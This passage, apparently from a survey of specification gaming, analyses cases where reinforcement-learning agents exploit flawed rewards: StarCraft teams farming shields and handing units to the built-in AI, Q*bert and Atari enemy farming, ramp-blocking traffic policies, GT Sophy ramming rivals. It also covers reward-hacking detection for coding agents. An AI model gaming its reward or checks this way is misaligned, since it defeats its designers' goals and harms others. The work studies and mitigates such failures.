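The second bracket compares the learners under equal conditions, as the designers intended. The first measures only how much easier the adversary made the task for the antagonist. Suppose two equally skilled robots would each score 90 with help and 10 under strong forces. The adversary earns 80 points by helping the antagonist and hindering the other robot, although neither robot has anything to learn from the other.

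Dharna and colleagues did not fully establish how the adversary distinguished the learners. They suggest that the two learners may have begun to move differently, so that the current state revealed which one was present. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the adversary could recognise. They call this collusion, but it wouldn't have required any agreement, since the adversary and the antagonist were trained on the same reward.

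PAIRED and sumo both directly reward an agent for another agent's loss, but for different reasons. A sumo wrestler is supposed to bring its opponent down, and Gleave's new opponents were supposed to find ways of beating their victims, so the designers had asked for that harm even when its form surprised them. In PAIRED, the protagonist's failures were supposed to show which skills it could learn. Unequal forces made it fail without showing any, so the harm was a loophole. Designers may therefore not have intended a particular harm even when their reward function includes a term for harm.

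Dennis and colleagues published a robotics experiment without the loophole. The adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot, but its only input was the time step, and both learners received the same forces. This makes θ_A equal to θ_P, so the first bracket is always zero. At full strength, an adversary rewarded only for failure drove the robot's reward to zero, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable. Dharna and colleagues don't say whether the earlier failure prompted this design. The drawback is that an adversary that can't observe the robot can't time its forces for when the robot is off balance, as the attacker in Zhang's experiment did.

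A similar loophole appears when the adversary is a teammate instead of a force. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), Lauffer, Shah, Dennis and colleagues point out that the adversary can sabotage the game whenever its partner is the protagonist. To prevent this, they allow the adversary only policies that would be the best response to some possible partner, so it may be hard to work with but can't ruin the task just for the sake of ruining it.

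To enforce this, they train the adversary to earn as much as it can with a helper agent, and train the helper to steer the adversary towards habits that cause trouble for the protagonist. In a kitchen game, an adversary trained this way discovered that its victim always expected the two cooks to pass each other clockwise. It walked anticlockwise, and the score fell from 240 to 4.6. Unlike sabotage, walking anticlockwise exposed a fault that the victim could learn to correct. In a game about collecting matching coins, protagonists trained with ordinary PAIRED finished with an average reward of 0.13, compared with 0.93 for those trained with the remedy.

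The remedy makes no difference in a zero-sum contest, because the policy that does the most damage to the opponent also gets the agent the highest reward, so it is already a best response. For example, a blocker that makes a runner fall over satisfies the rule.

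## Video games: opponents used as a source of points, as prey and as labour

Most video games follow hand-written rules instead of computing forces on rigid bodies, which MuJoCo does for the humanoid contests. A shot in StarCraft II subtracts points from the target's health, and an enemy chases the player because a programmer wrote a rule for it. Such games are not physics simulations, but they show most clearly how an agent can use another agent, because the rules assign a fixed value to each hit, kill and lost life. Nearly all the opponents are scripts that never learn and have no reward of their own, though they can lose health or the ability to act.

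### Enemies worth more alive

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents a set of small StarCraft II battles for testing teamwork. A separate learner controls each unit on one side and sees only that unit's surroundings, while the game's scripted program controls the enemy. The researchers judge a team by how often it wins, but the default training reward gives points for damage and for each kill as well as for victory.

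Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that an attacker must strip before it can damage their health. The shields recover if nobody hits the unit for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the reward also counted shield damage, and that trained teams exploited this by repeatedly letting a Protoss unit's shields recover and shooting them down again when they could have destroyed the unit.

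An example with mostly invented numbers shows when this pays. *Shapley Machine* (2025), which uses the same benchmark, gives the bonuses as 10 points for a kill and 200 for victory. Suppose that each point of damage earns 1 point, and that the last enemy has no shield left and 100 points of health. Finishing it off earns

W = 100 + 10 + 200 = 310.

The team could instead hold its fire, let the shield regrow, strip it again for D points and only then finish the enemy. If this takes k steps and the discount factor is γ, waiting is better when

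γᵏ(D + W) > W, which is the same as D > W(1/γᵏ − 1).

Samvelyan and colleagues used γ = 0.99. If the shield is worth 50 points and the cycle takes 10 steps, the right-hand side is about 33, so waiting gives the higher return. If the cycle takes 20 steps, the right-hand side is about 69, and killing the enemy at once is better. The comparison is the same after every cycle, so a team that gains by waiting once will gain by waiting again until the time limit gets close. Raising the victory bonus from 200 to 370 would remove the gain from waiting in the ten-step case, but a faster-growing shield would require a larger bonus.

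*Growing Action Spaces* (2019) describes a StarCraft reward designed so that damage never earns more than victory. Destroying all of the enemy's health earns 1, killing all its units earns 4, and winning earns 8. The design works if each point of health can be lost only once. If health regrows, the designer can subtract the regrowth from the reward, so that recovery followed by equal damage earns nothing overall.

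Samvelyan's account is first-hand but brief, and gives no scores. Dharna and colleagues say that the exploit was patched but not how. The flaw is in the reward function, which directly rewards harming the enemy. Oddly, this keeps the enemy alive longer than a team playing as intended would. Whether the cycle leaves the enemy worse off depends on whether the comparison is with a quick death or with being left alone.

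In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report that an agent trained on Elevator Action farmed points by staying on the first floor and killing the first enemy over and over. The player in this game is a secret agent who has to retrieve documents and reach the ground level of a building. According to *ElevatorAction*, the Farama Foundation's guide to the game as a training environment, players score by shooting enemies and visiting marked apartments.

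Toromanoff and colleagues call this loop of killing the same enemy forever the optimal strategy, though not the intended one. But they did not train the agent on the game's own score. As was common, they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counted no more than a small one. They describe the effect in Bowling, where ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Their agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. The loop may therefore be optimal only under the clipped reward. The evidence for the loop is a few sentences in the paper's conclusion, based on one training run per algorithm.

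This kind of farming can also happen without clipping. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, did not clip rewards, but their agent for the Atari game Alien still farmed enemies. It picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to the place where new enemies appear and killed them as they arrived. It could not tell when the invincibility ran out.

Toromanoff and colleagues suggest methods that would let an agent learn from rewards of very different sizes, but they don't report a fix for Elevator Action. They also propose ending a game once the agent has gone five minutes without a reward. This would stop an agent that is stuck, but not one that keeps earning a few points at a time from the same enemy.

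### An enemy lured off the edge

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their agents with an evolution strategy, a simple method from the 1970s, rather than with standard reinforcement learning. In each round, the program made 798 random variants of a neural network, played a game with each, and combined the best 50 into the next network.

One of the games was Q*bert, in which the player jumps between platforms to complete a level. An agent collected some points, then stopped trying to finish the level. It let an enemy follow it, waited until the enemy was right beside it, and jumped off the edge. The enemy jumped after it and died. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points for an extra one. The agent then repeated the trick, and could keep raising its score this way until the game reached its limit of 25,000 steps.

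The agent could learn this only because training games continued after it lost a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues chose that rule deliberately, to allow strategies that span several lives. Several well-known Atari agents were instead trained in games that ended at the first lost life. Under that rule, an agent that jumped would have earned points for one kill and then nothing more. Toromanoff and colleagues nevertheless advise against ending games at the first lost life, because it gives the agent extra help in learning to avoid death and makes comparisons between agents unfair. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report a fix.

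Their paper also helps explain why the two catalogues tell this story differently. They report, as *Specification Gaming Examples* does, that the agent lost a life and earned another. They mention a bug only when describing a different Q*bert agent, which finished the first level and then jumped about seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained nearly a million points for reasons the researchers could not explain. This happened in only 8 of 30 test games. Lehman and colleagues, who attribute the first agent's survival to a bug, may have combined the two stories.

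Killing enemies is an ordinary part of Q*bert and earns points, so an enemy's death alone is not specification gaming. The flaw is that the reward for a kill is enough to regain the life the agent loses in making it. The agent could therefore gain by abandoning the level, when the actual task was to complete it. The strategy also depended on the enemy's fixed rule for chasing the player, because the agent would have lost a life without earning any points if the enemy had stopped at the edge.

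### Leaving the work to others

Rewarding only the result of a StarCraft battle would remove any gain from the shield cycle. Samvelyan and colleagues offer this option, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about an exploit in the first experiments without reward shaping. The rewards were rising, and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. They then saw that the agents had learned to move their units out of the area where they controlled them. The software then handed the units back to StarCraft's built-in program, which was fairly good at fighting.

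If those experiments used the +1 and −1 rewards, leaving would have raised an untrained team's average reward. Such a team loses nearly every battle, so it averages about −1. If the built-in program commands two equal armies, each should win about half the time, for an average of about 0. The learners only had to keep walking to get the program's help, but to average more than 0 they would have had to control their units precisely and coordinate their attacks.

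This was a flaw in the environment. The reward measured victory, as the researchers intended, but the agents could win without learning anything about combat. The team changed the boundary so that the built-in program could no longer take over. StarCraft units normally return fire automatically when idle, but the published benchmark also disables this for the learners' units to limit the program's influence. Samvelyan and colleagues don't connect that change with the exploit.

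Dharna and colleagues say this exploit appeared after the shield exploit had been patched, which is hard to reconcile with Foerster's statement that it appeared in the first experiments. Rewarding only wins and losses would have stopped the shield cycle but not this exploit. Stopping this one required either changing the boundary or penalising the agents for handing over control. The built-in program lost no health and no ability to act, so the agents used it without harming it. The enemy units did suffer losses, but defeating them was the task.

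In a football video game, an attacker won by making its opponent take a throw-in. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a drill in which the attacker was supposed to score against a lone goalkeeper. Instead, the attacker kicked the ball out of play. The goalkeeper was the only player available to throw it back in, and had to go to the touchline to do so, which gave the attacker a clear shot.

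This is harm as a means, because the trick works only if the goalkeeper has to leave the goal to take the throw-in. If a teammate had taken it, kicking the ball out would only have given away possession. The flaw is in the environment, because the throw-in rule makes sense in a full match but not in a drill with one defender. Ending the drill when the ball goes out would close the loophole, though the spreadsheet lists no fix. The evidence is weak. The spreadsheet entry cites a conference presentation by Kurach and colleagues on Google Research Football, a simulator for training agents, and credits Michael Cohen for the example. The entry has no video and doesn't describe the learning algorithm or how often the agent used the trick.

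### Monsters that never fired

Some exploits use a bug in the game to disable an opponent. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an ice hockey case in which a game-playing program called PlayFun was about to lose when it triggered a bug that made an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw. The source for this case is a 2014 video. A similar exploit in a learned imitation of the game Doom is much better documented.

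In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tested whether an agent could learn a game by practising inside a neural network's predictions of it. In the Doom scenario they used, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, who has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

One network compressed each screen image into 64 numbers. A second network learned from 10,000 games of random play to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die, given the player's action. A small controller then trained by simulated evolution, using only these predictions in place of the real game.

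In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing a single shot in some games. When a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which can't happen in the real game. The predicting network was trained only on random play, and the controller's movements led to situations where its predictions were wrong. The controller also received that network's internal state as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber think made the errors easier to exploit. Such access isn't essential, as Gleave's team found when their humanoids learned to trigger errors in an opponent's network without access to its internal state.

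Ha and Schmidhuber made the exploit harder by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictions are. At higher temperatures, the controller can't rely on a particular movement to suppress a fireball. The table shows the average number of steps controllers survived after training at each temperature.

| Temperature | In the learned model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
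| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play in the real game survives for about 210 steps, so the controllers that did best in the learned model were no better than random in the real game. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller solved the real game, but its results varied widely between attempts. At 1.30, its average fell to just above 750 steps, and its results varied much less. Ha and Schmidhuber warn that too much randomness makes the learned model too hard for the controller to learn from, so finding a good temperature takes trial and error, with checks in the real game.

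The low-temperature results are ambiguous evidence of the exploit, however. At 0.10 the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, because the predicting network could no longer switch to a future that contained fireballs. A controller trained at that temperature had no fireballs to dodge, so it didn't need the exploit. The paper doesn't give the temperature at which the fireball-extinguishing controller was trained, so the size of the exploit's effect on the score is unknown.

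The controller survived by stopping the monsters from firing, which took away their ability to act, so the case has the form of harm used as a means. But these monsters existed only as patterns in a network's predictions, and the network could not keep track of how many there were. The monsters in the real game were unaffected and kept firing.

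## Highway merging: stopping some cars to raise the average speed

Researchers found most of the video-game cases by accident, and the evidence for each is a few sentences of description or a single training run. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately put flaws in reward functions and measured how agents of different ability behaved. In one test, a learned policy raised the average speed on a highway by stopping its own cars on the ramp.

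### The merging task

The test used Flow, research software that connects reinforcement learning to a traffic simulator called SUMO. SUMO moves cars along lanes using rules for how each car follows the one in front. It doesn't compute contact forces, and it enforces safety limits, so a policy can't gain anything by ramming other cars, but it can still delay them by blocking their way.

In the merging task, a ramp joins a highway. Most cars follow a standard formula for human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible while keeping a safe gap. The learned policy controls only a few cars. It receives the positions and speeds of those cars and their nearest neighbours, and sets how hard each car it controls accelerates or brakes.

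The true reward favoured short commutes and gentle acceleration. For the proxy, Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with the average speed of all the cars. *Correlated Proxies* found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes under a policy that imitates human driving, so a designer who checked the proxy against normal traffic would have found nothing wrong.

Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. A merging car makes cars on the main road brake, and there are many more of them than cars on the ramp, so the average speed was higher if the ramp car never joined. This left its passengers stuck and made the average commute longer.

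In *Correlated Proxies*, a later paper, policies trained on average speed with five random seeds also blocked the ramp. Their median true reward was about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for the policy that imitates human drivers and −930 for policies trained on the true reward. Researchers still use the task to test remedies, most recently in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026).

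### Why a stopped car can raise the average

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose there are 20 cars on the main road and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, the main-road cars travel at 26 metres per second and the ramp cars at 20. If the ramp cars stop, the main road speeds up to 30. The average speeds are

merging: (20 × 26 + 2 × 20) / 22 = 25.5

blocking: (20 × 30 + 2 × 0) / 22 = 27.3.

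Blocking earns the higher proxy reward, although two cars never arrive. Blocking earns more than merging whenever the cars on the main road gain more total speed than the cars on the ramp lose. Here the main road gains 20 × 4 = 80 and the ramp loses 2 × 20 = 40. With four ramp cars the two totals would be equal, and with five, merging would earn more.

Blocking the ramp can increase total commute time even though it raises the average speed. Over 600 metres, it saves each of the 20 main-road drivers about 3 seconds, or about 62 seconds in total. Two stopped drivers together lose more than that once each has waited 31 seconds, and their loss grows for as long as they wait. The average speed at any moment doesn't reflect this growing loss, because a stopped car's speed is zero whether it has just stopped or has waited an hour.

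### Is the blocking a means?

The policy controls the car it stops, unlike in most of the earlier cases, where the harmed agent was a rival. But the policy's reward doesn't depend on whether that particular car arrives. The simulator contains no passengers, so the car's commute time has to represent their loss. Any simulated drivers queuing behind the car are also harmed, because they can't move.

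To apply the prevention test, we suppose that the ramp cars joined the highway even when the policy told them to brake. In the invented example, traffic on the main road would slow to 26 again and the average would fall from 27.3 to 25.5. Keeping the ramp cars off the highway is therefore a means to the higher score.

If a bridge instead carried the ramp cars straight to their destinations at 20 metres per second, nobody would be stuck, the main road would still flow at 30, and the average would rise to 29.1. The policy therefore gains from a clear merge, while the passengers' lost time slightly lowers its score. But the simulated road has no bridge, so the policy can clear the merge only by leaving the ramp cars where they are. Pan and colleagues ran neither of these interventions, so the conclusion depends on their explanation that merging slows the main road.

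### An earlier case on the same kind of road

A year earlier, Cui, Macke and colleagues (2021) found in *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* that a policy could manipulate average speed in Flow by a different method. Their policy controlled one in ten cars on a 600-metre highway and none on the ramp. They trained it with three rewards and compared the results with simulated human traffic.

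| Reward | Cars entering per hour | Cars leaving per hour | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 1,725 | 1,558 | 7.3 |
| Average speed | 1,408 | 1,379 | 19.3 |
| Flow's original reward | 1,769 | 1,725 | 19.0 |
| Number of cars leaving | 1,865 | 1,804 | 16.2 |

The policy trained to maximize average speed produced the fastest traffic, but 11 percent fewer cars got through than with human drivers alone. Cui and colleagues explain that a car can slow down just after entering the simulated road, which stops the cars behind it from entering. The speed of the blocked cars doesn't count towards the average, and the cars already on the road have more room to accelerate.

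Flow's original reward also depends on speed, but it did not have this effect. It measures how far the cars are from a desired speed, using the square root of the summed squares of the differences, and adds a penalty for following too closely. Squaring makes one stopped car count for more than several slightly slow ones. In the invented example, with a desired speed of 30, the distance is

merging: √(20 × 4² + 2 × 10²) = 22.8

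blocking: √(2 × 30²) = 42.4.

A smaller distance is better, so this reward favours merging, at least with these numbers. Combining the same speeds differently can therefore reverse which behaviour the reward favours.

Cui and colleagues recommend counting the cars that leave the road, because holding cars back eventually reduces that number. This prevents the trick they found but doesn't guarantee the ramp a fair share. The ramp supplied at most about 200 cars an hour and the main road about 2,000, so closing the ramp would still raise the count if it let more than 200 extra cars an hour through on the main road. They also mention reducing the longest delay of any single vehicle as a possible objective, which would count a stranded driver however many others benefited.

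In another of their experiments, each controlled car received a reward at every step for the average speed of all traffic, but only until it left the road. One policy stopped a car and let merging cars go past at full speed. Only 271 cars an hour got through. Even the average speed, which the cars were rewarded for, fell to 1.5 metres per second, far below that of human drivers.

The reason is that the reward accumulates over time. If all the cars travel at speed v on a road of length L, each car earns a reward proportional to v at every step but stays on the road for a time L/v. Its total is proportional to

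v × L/v = L,

which doesn't depend on speed at all. A car that travels faster earns more per step for fewer steps. A stationary car, by contrast, can continue to collect reward from the movement of others. Cui and colleagues describe the resulting policy as a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it did not raise its reward. When they added a bonus for leaving the road, traffic rose to 1,745 cars an hour.

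### Three ways to misspecify a reward

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of flaw in a proxy reward. All three have a version in the traffic simulator.

In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right factors but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, it might penalise lane changes or acceleration too lightly compared with commute time.

An *ontological* misspecification uses a different measurement to represent the same idea. Average speed and average commute time both reasonably measure congestion, but a policy that optimises one can make the other much worse, as happened with the blocked ramp.

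In a *scope* misspecification, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. In the traffic version, the proxy measured speeds only near the merge, so a policy could improve its score by moving the congestion elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found a similar flaw in an average speed that left out the cars waiting to enter.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four environments: traffic, a simulated epidemic in which the agent sets the level of restrictions, the Atari game Riverraid, and a simulator of diabetes treatment. They counted a proxy as misaligned if the true reward fell as the agents became more capable.

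| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Counts speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives too little weight to health | Weights | No | No |
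| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Treatment cost replaces health | Concept | Yes | No |

Four of the nine flaws did no damage by this measure. A wrong proxy is harmless if the behaviour that scores best on it also does well on the true reward. This may explain why penalising acceleration too lightly in the traffic proxy did no damage. Sharp braking starts waves of stop-and-go traffic that lengthen everyone's commute, so rewarding short commutes already encourages smooth driving, even if the acceleration penalty is too small. Pan and colleagues don't test this explanation.

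Only one of the four misweighted proxies caused damage, compared with three of the four that used the wrong concept and the only one with the wrong scope. This suggests that slightly wrong weights are less dangerous than measuring the wrong thing. But the researchers chose the nine flaws themselves, and larger weighting errors might have done more harm. Because the flaws were chosen this way, five out of nine is also not an estimate of how often flawed rewards go wrong in practice.

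Whether a policy counts as misaligned also depends on what the researchers put into the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network that ignored political cost imposed restrictions early, which kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the highest level of restrictions lower than under the smaller network. It still scored worse on the true reward, because that reward penalized restrictions imposed while few people were visibly ill. Someone who cared less about political cost might prefer this supposedly misaligned policy, but few people would prefer the policy that blocked the ramp.

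### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues varied four things that might make an agent better at exploiting a proxy.

The experiment compared neural networks of different widths and depths. Cars controlled by the larger networks blocked the ramp, while cars controlled by the smaller ones merged.

One experiment in the traffic simulator varied the precision of the policy's actions by rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. With coarse rounding, a policy that wants a small correction may have to make a large one or none. As the rounding became finer, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

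In Riverraid, more training at first improved both rewards, but the true reward later declined as the agent continued to optimise the proxy. The table above lists the same flaw in the weight on smooth movement as harmless, presumably because it reflects the comparison between network sizes. A flaw that looks safe when one kind of capability is varied can therefore cause damage when another is.

To vary the quality of observations, they changed how many people were tested for infection in the simulated epidemic. More testing gives the agent a more accurate picture of the outbreak. The agent's proxy reward was similar at higher testing rates, but its true reward was slightly lower.

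These results support Krakovna and colleagues' point about the Lego arm, that a flawed reward can look sound until a better learner optimises it. They are stronger evidence than the Lego anecdote because the reward stayed the same while the learner changed. But they do not show that capability is always harmful. With four of the proxies, larger networks did not lower the true reward, and even in the traffic simulator, an agent trained on the true reward would benefit from being more capable.

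### Changes without warning

In four of the five misaligned cases, the true reward dropped sharply at some level of capability instead of declining gradually, and the agent's behaviour changed at the same point. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. Someone who tested only the smaller traffic networks would have seen cars merging properly and might have expected a larger network to merge slightly better.

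The invented example suggests one reason why the behaviour jumps from merging to blocking. Suppose that the ramp cars merged at 10 metres per second instead of 20 and forced the main road down to 22. The average speed would be

(20 × 22 + 2 × 10) / 22 = 20.9,

which is worse than either a proper merge or a complete stop. A policy that gradually slowed its merging would lose reward until it stopped altogether, so training is unlikely to produce a mild version of the behaviour first. This doesn't explain why the larger networks found the better-scoring strategy and the smaller ones did not, and the paper does not establish the cause. The later runs in *Correlated Proxies* compare training objectives rather than network sizes, so they do not test the sudden change.

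Recent work on language models has had some success in predicting when reward hacking will become common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied models that learned to write code in environments with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts exploited a loophole. A model's hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Some models that rarely hacked at first reached it in fewer steps than models that started with higher rates.

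A small simulator, fitted to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion. Across eight training set-ups, the predicted median onset was wrong by 11 percent on average. Estimates from five actual runs of the larger model were wrong by 24 percent, because the onset varied considerably between runs.

This is better than having no warning, but it solves an easier problem than the one in the traffic simulator. The researchers already knew the loopholes, had a program that recognised when a model used them, and had reference runs that showed how hacking spreads. A designer watching small traffic networks merge normally would have had no examples of blocking to learn from.

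### Detecting an aberrant policy

Because behaviour can change suddenly, Pan and colleagues proposed checking each new policy for anomalies. In their detection task, Polynomaly, a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and scores how anomalous the unknown policy is. It can't use the true reward, since a designer who could compute that reliably would have less need of a detector.

Their baseline detectors compared the actions that the two policies would take in the same situations. One of the measures they used was the Hellinger distance. If the trusted policy takes action a with probability p(a) and the unknown policy takes it with probability q(a), the distance H is given by

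H² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) × q(a)),

where the sum covers all possible actions. It is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they have no actions in common. For example, if the trusted policy moves forward on the ramp with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1, while the unknown policy does the reverse, then H² is 0.4 and H is about 0.63.

The distance is the same if the two policies are swapped, so it doesn't show which one is worse. A new policy that merges much better than the trusted one would also score high. A person can use the comparison to decide where to look, but still has to judge whether the difference is an improvement.

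Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen aberrant policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Some results were above 80 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one test, so none was reliable enough to be the only check on a policy.

In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) followed Pan's team in treating reward hacking as an anomaly to pick out from other behaviour, this time in coding agents. They asked language models to find the hacks among 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, about half of them benign. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged each session alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. The score combines missed hacks and false alarms,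 so it isn't directly comparable with Pan's figures. Models also did better when a larger share of the sessions in a group were benign, which gave them more normal behaviour to compare with.

Until recently, each dataset of this kind had its own labels and format, which made detectors hard to compare. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 rows from eleven public datasets into a single benchmark.

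## Gran Turismo racing: teaching an agent not to ram its rivals

Pan's traffic reward had no term for the drivers stuck on the ramp. Designers sometimes foresee that an agent will harm others and penalize the harm in its reward. Sony AI did this when it trained its agent GT Sophy to race against people in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, but its agents still went through a phase of ramming rivals. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes sportsmanship as the hardest problem of the project.

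### The simulator and the agent

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built GT Sophy. The game updates each car's motion 60 times a second, and the agent adjusts its steering and its acceleration or braking ten times a second. The agent receives a map of the track ahead, measurements of its own car such as the load on each tyre, and the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars. It represents each rival as a single point, with no length or width.

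The game runs only in real time, so training was slow. Agents that could race in traffic took 7 to 12 days to train on about 20 PlayStations, each running up to 20 cars. The discount factor was 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counted about 35 percent as much as an immediate one.

### Rewards for speed and for passing

The reward at each step was a weighted sum of several terms, and the team tuned the weights by hand for each track. These are the terms that don't concern collisions with other cars:

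| Term | Value at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off course |
| Leaving the course | −(time spent off course) × speed² |
| Walls | −(time touching a wall) × speed² |
| Tyre slip | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), summed over the four tyres |
| Passing | (gap before − gap after), summed over nearby rivals |

The gap is the distance along the track from the agent to a rival, and is negative if the rival is behind. Only rivals within 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind count.

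The progress term comes from *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020), which used it as a proxy for lap time. Some of the other terms discourage shortcuts. On the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, the off-course penalty rose with speed instead of speed squared, and the team doubled it at two chicanes where corners were easy to cut. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) explains that its wall penalty stops the agent from using walls to change direction quickly.

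With the progress reward alone, an agent behind a fast rival learned to follow it rather than risk a crash. The passing term gave the agent a reason to overtake. It rewards an agent for gaining ground on a rival and penalizes it equally for losing ground, so the agent can't gain extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and passing the same car. The reward for the StarCraft teams that let an enemy's shield regrow had no matching penalty.

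However, the passing term also rewards ramming, because it measures only how the gap between the cars changes. If the agent knocks a rival from 10 metres ahead to 20 metres behind, it earns 30 points before weighting, the same as it would for a clean pass.

### Who caused the collision?

In Gran Turismo competitions, human stewards review each incident and decide whether to give a penalty, which forces the driver to slow to 100 kilometres per hour in marked zones. They usually accept slight accidental contact. The rules are ambiguous, and stewards also consider how the contact affected the other car's race. In October 2026, stewards reviewed a disputed last-lap incident involving Takuma Miyazono, who had raced against GT Sophy, and called it hard racing, according to Harrison-Lord (2026) in *Gran Turismo World Series Nations Cup*.

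GT Sophy trained without stewards to judge collisions, and the game detected when two cars touched but not who was to blame. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the first agents tested against skilled drivers received a penalty for every collision, including those that other drivers caused. These agents sometimes braked too early or gave way when a rival approached. When the team made the penalty very large, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round the track alone.

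The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a program to recognise fault, so it wrote rules by hand, based on the available data and conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let the agent hit rivals without penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. Penalising every collision punishes some innocent contact, but under a rule based on fault, some deliberate-looking contact can also go unpunished, and the agent learns to exploit those cases during training.

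Just over a week before GT Sophy's first public event, the team tested it against drivers from Polyphony Digital, the game's developer. The agents pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The drivers warned that such agents would be thrown out of a real event. Sony AI attributes the behaviour to loopholes in the fault rules.

### Why one price was not enough

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a single penalty can fail at any size. Suppose that an agent behind a rival has three options. Giving way earns nothing. A clean attempt to pass earns g but leads to accidental contact with probability q. Ramming earns G, which is larger because a rival that has spun off can't pass back. If every collision costs c, the average rewards are

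giving way: 0

passing cleanly: g − qc

ramming: G − c.

Passing cleanly is the best option only if

(G − g) / (1 − q) < c < g / q.

If trying to pass cleanly gains the agent 20 (g), ramming gains 60 (G), giving way gains nothing, and a clean attempt has a 0.5 chance of accidental contact (q), no contact penalty makes clean passing the best option. The penalty would have to be above 80 for clean passing to beat ramming, but below 40 for it to beat giving way. The agent instead rams when the penalty is below 60 and gives way when it is above 60. If better driving cuts the chance of accidental contact to 0.2, any penalty between 50 and 100 makes clean passing the best option.

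This fits Sony AI's explanation that the final agents could compete despite a penalty for every collision because, by then, they drove better around other cars and had trained against better opponents. The right penalty therefore depends on how well the agent drives and how its rivals behave, so a penalty that works for one agent may make another timid.

### Three penalties

In the week before the event, the team settled on a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for the worst kinds. Each had its own weight:

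- *Any collision:* −1 whenever the agent touches another car, regardless of fault.
- *Rear-ending:* −(difference in velocity)² for each car ahead that the agent hits.
- *Unsporting collision:* −1 if the agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a bend, unless a rival ran into the back of it there.

Doubling the difference in speed quadruples the rear-end penalty, so a hard hit is penalized far more than a nudge. The unsporting-collision penalty applied only at Sarthe, where raising the penalty for any collision had made the agent very timid.

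In the model above, suppose any contact carries a penalty of 10 and ramming a further 60. At q = 0.5, ramming now earns −10 and a clean attempt 15, so even the less skilled agent should pass cleanly. This assumes the extra penalty never applies to accidental contact, but the real rear-end penalty applied even when a rival braked unexpectedly.

Sony AI says that the penalty for any collision prevented the agent from finding loopholes. In the model, however, a small flat penalty removes only the loopholes that earn less than the penalty. If the selective rules miss a particular way of ramming, the agent loses only 10 for using it and still earns 50.

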